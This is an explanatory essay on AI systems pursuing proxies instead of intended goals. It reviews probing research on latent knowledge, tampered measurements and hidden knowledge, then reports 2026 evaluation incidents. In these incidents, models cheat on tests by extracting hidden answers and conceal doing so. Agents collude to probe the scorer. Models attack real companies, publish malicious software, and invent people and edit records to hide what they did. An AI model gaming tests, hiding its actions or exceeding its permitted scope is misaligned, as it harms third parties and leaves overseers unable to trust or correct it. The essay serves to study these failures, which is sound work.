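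Two of their other games show different ways this can go wrong. In one, agents learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. When they then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, they went for the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in training indicated whether colour or shape mattered, so it isn't obvious that this was a mistake. The other game rewarded agents only for opening chests, which required keys. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In tests with twice as many keys as chests, agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

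Designers can fix such problems if they know which things to separate. If they notice that the coin is always beside the wall, they can move some of the coins. They could likewise train Maria's robot on mornings when the alarm clock stops but she stays asleep. This is much harder for a concept like honesty, because honest answers and answers that people believe are honest coincide in nearly every case that people can label.

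Language models show a related separation between sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear, and other kinds of falsehood. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compared language models before and after the further training that turns them into chat assistants. Before that training, probes transferred fairly well between the two kinds of falsehood. Afterwards they transferred much less well, because the models represented sycophancy more separately. A probe trained to recognise ordinary false statements could therefore miss the falsehoods a chat assistant tells to please its user, though this doesn't show that training gave the models a goal of pleasing people.

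### Looking for truth without labels

If people's labels can't separate the truth from what people believe, one response is to stop using labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed *contrast-consistent search*, which looks inside a language model for something that behaves logically as truth should. It works as follows:

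1. Take a yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and write it out once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No".
2. Record the model's internal numbers for both versions, and remove the average difference between texts that end in "Yes" and texts that end in "No".
3. Train a probe that turns each version into a probability of being true, written p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No".
4. Choose the probe that minimises the following loss over many questions:

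(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is small when the probe is confident. For example, a probe that gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No" has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while one that gives 0.5 to both has a loss of 0.25.

Across ten datasets, contrast-consistent search was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to encourage models to continue with wrong answers. This didn't mislead most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of contrast-consistent search on the same model rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%.

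A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss doesn't single out truth. For any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether a question mentions a banana, a probe can give p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the property holds, and the reverse when it doesn't. The probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero, the lowest possible value. Which property the search finds therefore depends on the model and the training procedure.

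The theorem does not show whether this happens in practice, so Farquhar and colleagues tested it on film reviews. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. On Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, the probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%, which is no better than guessing. Many of the probes had instead learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

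In a more realistic version, the prompt included a statement that a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, again chosen at random. The probes learned Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a third experiment, the prompt described Alice's views only in general terms, and almost half the probes still learned her opinion on the relevant examples. The search was meant to distinguish what is true from what somebody believes, but it could find the belief instead.

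Later work supports this criticism. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tried to improve the method, but noted that removing the most prominent feature from the data doesn't make knowledge the next most prominent one. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) introduced a newer way to train models without labels and tested its limits on pairs of poems in which the better poem was defined as the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than guessing, because nothing the model had learned about good poems linked their quality to the sun. A search without labels can recover a concept that is already prominent in the model, but it cannot identify which concept the designers have in mind.

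### Models that answer wrongly for Bob

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) trained language models to make systematic errors, so that it was known in advance when a model's answer would be false. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a particular kind of error when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, for instance, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, as in 43 + 25 = 78. Training eight base models on each of 12 tasks produced 96 "quirky" models.

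They then trained probes only on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. This imitates cases where people can check simple, honest answers and want to know the truth about difficult, dishonest ones. They scored each probe by its chance of ranking a randomly chosen true answer above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5. A probe that learned Bob's errors scored 0.53 on average, and one trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts scored 0.87. The best method scored 0.79 on this hard test, which recovers about 75% of the gap between those two scores. On questions no harder than the training ones, it recovered 89%.

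This is encouraging, because a probe that had learned to predict the model's output would have fitted Alice's answers equally well. Most probes learned something closer to the truth, at least in the middle layers. In later layers, some followed the model's output instead. ARC's work makes the same distinction between a direct translator and a human simulator, except that the wrong reporter here copies the model instead of a person.

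Contrast-consistent search recovered 54% of the gap when it used only Alice's easy questions, but 15% when it used all the questions, including Bob's. The extra data hurt it, even though a method that needs no labels should benefit from data that nobody can label. Bob's answers may have given the search another prominent feature to find.

The setting is easier than the one that worries ARC, because Bob's errors follow simple rules and people know the right answers. Probes can also fail when the kind of falsehood changes. In the 2026 tests, *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* found that probes on Llama-3.3-70B transferred well among five kinds of truth. But a probe trained on a set called "expectation-inverted lying" scored about 0.28 on those five kinds, meaning it ranked a false statement above a true one about 72% of the time. A probe trained on every kind together did well on all of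 them, so the model did contain a general signal for truth that probes trained on a single kind sometimes missed.

More recent experiments have used models trained to hide information. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained a model to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. They could recover the word both by examining the model's internal numbers and by questioning it cleverly. Later that year, in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, a larger group trained models to use knowledge while denying that they had it. One model wrote replies suited to a female user but claimed not to know the user's gender. The most effective way to uncover the hidden knowledge was to write the first words of the model's answer and let it continue.

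### Tampered measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turned ARC's diamond vault into a test that researchers could run. Each example includes several measurements meant to show whether an event happened. In a *trusted* set, the measurements are always right. In an *untrusted* set, all the measurements are sometimes positive even though the event didn't happen. The task is to tell these fake successes from real ones without being told what really happened in any of the untrusted examples.

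In the diamond dataset, the vault is a list in a short Python program, and the diamond is an item in the list. Some lines of code are meant to protect the diamond and others to steal it. The program then measures the shine and hardness of the vault's contents and prints a description of them. In a fake success, the code might remove the diamond, leave an equally hard rock, and rewrite the shine measurement and the description so that they always indicate a diamond.

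| Dataset | What people want to know | Measurements | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Whether the diamond is still in the list | Shine, hardness and a printed description | Four new techniques beat the simple ones |
| Generated stories | Whether an AI in a story will reach its profit target | The bank's website, a call to the bank and the transaction records | Three new techniques beat the simple ones, but none came close to a model trained on the true answers |
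| Text properties | Whether a text meets a condition | Three kinds of change that an editor makes when it does | Two new techniques beat the simple ones |
| Function correctness | Whether a program always works | Five to ten test cases | The simple techniques did better than the new ones |

One of the new techniques looks for cases where the measurements disagree, which suggests that somebody tried to tamper with them and only partly succeeded. A probe trained to recognise such cases may also recognise successful tampering. The technique did best on the stories. But the text and programming datasets contain no failed tampering attempts that leave strong evidence, which Roger and colleagues think makes those datasets much less realistic.

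The results are hard to summarise with one number. The paper gives conflicting accounts of the diamond dataset, saying in one place that the best techniques come close to the score of a probe trained on the true answers, and in another that they do not. In the stories, GPT-4 supplied both the measurements and the "true" answers, which is a further weakness. The researchers also wrote the tampering themselves, and a system searching for plans that get past a detector might find tampering unlike anything in the dataset.

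Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, suspected that tests of such methods had been too easy. Many datasets have no feature more prominent than truth, contain equal numbers of true and false examples, and include only questions with definite answers. For each of these properties, they built datasets that lacked it. They tested methods that use no labels and methods that train on easy questions in the hope of answering harder ones. No method did reliably well on any of the three challenges, and combining methods helped only partly.

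*MechELK* (May 2026) reported finding the right answer inside language models in 78.3% of cases where the models had answered wrongly or evasively. It locates features that seem to carry knowledge, then changes them to check that they affect the answer and don't just correlate with it. This is a sensible response to the "Banana" problem. However, the figure comes from the method's own developers, and a high average doesn't address Canavan and colleagues' point that results depend heavily on which questions people choose.

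### Whether language models have solved the problem

*The Pointer Resolution Problem*, a forum post published by February 2024, describes an imagined eighteenth-century altruist who is deciding whether to eat meat and asks whether animals have souls. A helpful person today could explain modern theories of moral status or just answer the question the altruist was trying to ask. The post raises the possibility that an AI's own concepts are similarly rough. If designers found the AI's concept of what its users intend and directed its planning at that concept, this might work for a while. But as the AI learned more, it could refine the concept in several ways, and the original pointer would not determine which. The post suggests directing the AI at its target throughout training, so that its understanding of the target improves along with its abilities.

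A commenter replied that language models have made the problem much easier, because a model only has to interpret people's concepts correctly, not share them. The commenter argued that language models necessarily learn to do this, since predicting text requires working out what its writers mean. This includes mistaken concepts, because a model learns what people believe about souls just as it learns what they believe about unicorns. Designers could therefore specify what they mean in an ordinary sentence, such as an instruction to make the decision that humans would collectively want, without locating the concept inside the network.

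Others objected that people's own concepts may be no better than the altruist's. One thought moral status was about as confused an idea as souls. The commenter answered that scientific revolutions have become rarer, which suggests that our concepts now fit the world better. The objector replied that better predictions don't show this, and that physicists were also confident in the late nineteenth century.

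Another suggestion was to choose plans that do reasonably well on every plausible reading of a goal. Suppose one plan scores 4 on both of two readings, and another scores 4 on one and 9 on the other. A rule based only on the worst score ranks them equally. Adding the logarithms of the scores ranks the second plan higher, and still penalises plans that do terribly on either reading. One commenter doubted that an AI could keep track of all the readings, though another pointed out that planners already handle enormous numbers of possible plans.

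The optimistic argument is stronger for language models than for the CoinRun agent, which had only its reward to learn from. That reward never distinguished the coin from the wall, but someone can tell a language model to get the coin even if it isn't at the end. An instruction can distinguish two things that no training example has separated, provided the model understands the instruction and acts on it.

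The quirky models show that a network can understand a sentence without acting on it. When "Bob" appeared, probes trained on the correct answers could still read the truth from the network's final layer, scoring about 0.86, compared with 0.87 when "Alice" appeared. The model gave Bob's answer anyway. Similarly, the models that denied knowing a user's gender had in fact learned it. Researchers produced these mismatches deliberately, so the results show that a model's behaviour can differ from what it has learned, but not how often this happens in ordinary training.

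The commenter accepted part of this. He said that pointing a model at something with a prompt depends so much on the prompt that other text in it could redirect the model, and he thought this was a good reason to locate the relevant concepts inside the network after all. He also said developers had already tried Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training models with written principles, with moderate success.

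Training on human feedback adds a further difficulty, because doing what the user means and doing what the rater will approve of earn the same reward whenever the rater judges correctly, just as reaching the coin and reaching the wall did. Language models largely understand ordinary requests, but experiments with planted errors and secrets can only partly show whether they act on that understanding when a rater couldn't tell the difference.

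## What systems in use have taken their instructions to refer to

Laboratories and evaluators have reported cases from 2026 in which capable models acted on the wrong thing without researchers having planted any errors. These cases have three kinds of cause. A system may misidentify the referent, as the household robot would if it mistook Maria's twin sister for Maria. It may identify the referent correctly but pursue a proxy for it. Or the designers' pointer may be wrong, as when a family writes the wrong name in an instruction.

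Most of the detailed records come from tests of what models can do, often with the safeguards of released products switched off, so they aren't a sample of everyday use.

### Passing the tests without doing the task

When automatic tests score a programming task, completing the task can mean solving the problem or just getting a passing score. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, encountered this difference in June when it tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the model attempted more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day.

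METR says a model cheats when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it obtained information about hidden tests, and in another it obtained hidden code that showed the expected answer.

| How METR counts cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
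| As failure (the usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, by discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

In an invented example, a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if the cheating attempts are discarded and 80% if cheating counts as success. Only the 30% rate would put tasks of this length beyond the model's time horizon. METR doesn't consider any of its three estimates a robust measure of what GPT-5.6 Sol can do.

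A model that extracts a hidden answer has probably understood the question, so these look like cases of pursuing a proxy for the intended goal. The evaluators' wording may have contributed, since METR believes that prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

Concealment is better evidence that a model knew its result wasn't what people had asked for. METR noted that GPT-5.6 Sol had concealed misbehaviour, and the incidents that OpenAI shared with METR included attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence. (OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says that it changed none of its conclusions as a result.)

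Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* gives similar evidence about early versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In one test, the model came across the answer to a numerical task in a database it wasn't supposed to read. It didn't admit this, and gave a confidence interval that was "tight but not implausibly tight". A tool that translates a model's internal activity into words produced a description of it planning to cheat while keeping "plausible deniability". Such tools can produce false descriptions, but this description matches what the model did. Anthropic was fairly confident that the model was trying to complete its task by unwanted means and had no hidden goal of its own.

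### An attack aimed at the scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a *capture-the-flag* cybersecurity test. In this kind of test, an agent has to retrieve a secret piece of data, the flag, to prove that it has broken into the system protecting it. The designers use the flag as a proxy for whether the agent can exploit a particular weakness. They had unintentionally told many of the agents to exploit a weakness that nobody could exploit, so those instructions referred to a solution that didn't exist.

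Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Within hours of making contact, agents had worked out how to produce correct flags without doing the tasks, but they believed the scorer would also read their records and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. About 700 agents joined an attack that Wijk and colleagues conclude was mainly meant to find out how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. As far as the researchers know, OpenAI had never set up a check of the agents' records, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed.

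These agents knew what their task was, and they joined the attack despite recognising that it was out of scope. They were wrong about the scorer, part of which existed only in their model of the test. Their behaviour looks similar to what Cohen and his co-authors had predicted, which was that advanced agents would run experiments to find out what controls their reward. Some agents also risked failing their own task by taking part in experiments to get information for the others. Cohen's agent would do this only if its own reward made up for the loss. But some of those who took part believed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they may have had little to lose.

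The conclusion about motive comes from the agents' messages and written reasoning. The three investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises to go through about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

### Real companies in a fictional exercise

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described six runs in which Claude models gained access to the systems of three real organisations during capture-the-flag exercises. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misconfiguration. The prompts also set no limits on where to look for the flag. Anthropic said in July that the models did this because they took the real systems for parts of the exercise.

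In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and withdrew much of that explanation, which had relied on what the models said they believed. By then its researchers had replayed the transcripts from chosen points, changed the evidence given to the model and counted how often it still went ahead. They found that the incidents differed considerably.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that it recognised as real. Its task was to find the name of someone who used a fictional company's chat application. After about 1,800 unsuccessful actions against the right target, it came across a real company with a nearly identical name, attacked it, downloaded user records and deleted an account. Its reasoning described the website and the users as real. When researchers paused the transcript and asked, it said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it had authorisation.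 When they asked who had authorised it, it conceded every time that its actions weren't permitted.

On Kripke's account of names, the name in the prompt led back to the people who had invented the company, so it never referred to the real one. The model went by the matching name and by the fact that it could reach the website from the exercise. Replays of the transcript support this diagnosis:

| What researchers added | How often the model acted on the real company's site |
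|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 67% |
| A notice on the site that access wasn't permitted | 23%, almost always just reading |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

More evidence that the company was real made no difference, because the model already accepted that it was. Evidence about permission made a large difference, so the model was mistaken about what the exercise covered. It was also careless, because its reasoning questioned ownership or permission in only 1.5% of replays, even though it gave an average probability of 25% to a real company with no connection to the exercise when asked what the system was.

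### Whether the belief in a simulation was genuine

Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described the internet as simulated during a run in which it published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and then gained access to a security company's live database. Anthropic's researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run on its own, and the copies judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly described the evidence as real only 1% of the time.

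The comparison is a little unfair, because the copies saw the evidence without the prompt that said there was no internet access. Suppose that, given the prompt, the chance of being on the real internet was 1 in 1,000, and each piece of evidence was four times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Five pieces would bring the odds to about even, and ten would make the real internet about 1,000 times as likely as a simulation. The hundreds of pieces in the run should therefore have outweighed the prompt, unless a single elaborate simulation could have produced them all, which was the explanation the model kept giving.

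If this belief was driving the model's actions, weakening it should have changed them, much as moving the coin in CoinRun showed what the agents were really following. Researchers added signs of a real internet just before the model committed to publishing the package. The share of replays in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without the added signs. Such doubts therefore had little effect on what Mythos 5 did, though this doesn't prove that it knew the truth, because a model can mention a possibility without believing it. Only a flat statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22% of replays.

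The model's answers also depended on who it thought would read them. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of cases when researchers described the question as private, compared with 13% otherwise. In 44 of the 234 actions where its reasoning mentioned a simulation, readings of its internal activity showed signs that it took the internet to be real. Anthropic considers these readings weak evidence.

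The belief seems to have mattered more for an unreleased research model in another of the incidents. After its assigned target shut down, the model ran tests to see whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica, and attacked unrelated organisations. It stopped when it recognised a real company's name. In July, Anthropic had presented this as an encouraging sign, but in replays from that point the model backed off only 5.5% of the time. It always backed off when researchers inserted a statement into its reasoning that the company was real, and never did when they inserted one that the internet was simulated. The model had misidentified its targets, though its reasoning favoured the answer that let it continue. While deciding, it judged 31% of the evidence to be real, compared with 66% for a separate copy. It also gave up readily when the instructions let it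 do so without penalty.

The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which never described the internet as simulated. After accidentally making its own target unreachable, it tried eight times to abandon the task, but a fault in Anthropic's software prevented this. It then attacked someone else's machines. When researchers asked what the machines were, it said in 79% of its answers that they had been built for the exercise, and in the rest that they were real systems taking part in it.

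### Open internet access and mixed causes

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, deliberately gave models internet access in a test of its own, whereas the models in Anthropic's tests had been given a false statement about the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to persuade its maintainer, who refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

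This suggests that the agent expected people to object, but it could have expected the same of characters in a fictional scenario. AISI could not be certain when the agent understood that it was acting on the real world. Some prompts had led agents to believe, wrongly, that no solution existed within the scope of the task. This can't fully explain their behavior, because agents acted the same way in some runs where they had everything they needed. In October, AISI (2026) followed up by analyzing how alignment failures, including failures to respect limits, had contributed.

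Meta reported a breach in August. According to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), a misconfiguration by Irregular, an outside evaluation company, gave a Meta model internet access, and the model exploited a weakness in a third party's service. In *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, Huo (2026) called Meta's statement "very brief and vague". Nobody outside Meta can say whether the model misidentified its target without an account of what it took the service to be.

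Few of the incidents have a single cause:

| Case | Did the model misidentify something? | Did it pursue a proxy? | Did the designers make an error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol's coding tasks | Probably not | Yes, a passing score | Perhaps, in the wording |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Yes, how the scorer worked | Yes, a passing score | Yes, many tasks were impossible |
| Opus 4.7 | Yes, what the exercise covered | Yes, the flag | Yes, the company's name and the statement about the internet |
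| Mythos 5, Anthropic's test | It said so, but this had little effect on its actions | Yes, the flag | Yes, the statement about the internet |
| Research model | Yes, after biased reasoning | Yes, the flag | Yes, the statement about the internet |
| Opus 4.6 | Yes, whose machines they were | Partly, though it tried to stop | Yes, the same statement, and no working way to stop |
| Mythos 5, AISI's test | Unclear | Yes, the flag | In some runs |
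| Meta's model | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, the misconfiguration |

Designers' errors appear in almost every row partly because a model in a properly sealed test can't reach a real company, however it interprets its situation. The incidents therefore come disproportionately from tests that somebody had set up badly.

### How often systems identify the right thing

Anthropic's figure of six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine runs out of 43, or about one in five, a count that *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) also gives. Neither figure measures how often models misidentify their targets. Anthropic's total includes every run in which a model might have had internet access, even if the model never came across something it could mistake for its target. AISI's figure comes from one hard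 task, and some of the nine runs may not have involved a mistake about the target.

Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts, well beyond its cybersecurity tests, and found no other incident of similar or worse severity. This is good evidence that serious cases are rare. It is much weaker evidence about small mistakes, because the search was for severe incidents involving internet access.

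The same records also show many successes. Opus 4.7 worked on the correct target for about 1,800 actions before it found the wrong one. METR estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person 11 hours, even when cheating counts as failure. A model that regularly confused one file or function with another could hardly do that. In AISI's test, 112 of the 122 runs involved no unsanctioned action.

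Newer models also did better when Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after saying that their surroundings were simulated, which this time was true. The test therefore can't distinguish a model that correctly recognises a simulation from one that would say the same thing on the real internet.

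None of these reports measures how often an assistant picks the right person, place or file in everyday requests. Anthropic thinks the behaviour in its incidents is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking the model to carry out a cyberattack. That is plausible for attacks on strangers, but it doesn't cover mistakes such as a wrong delivery or an email to the wrong Maria, which the family might correct without reporting them.
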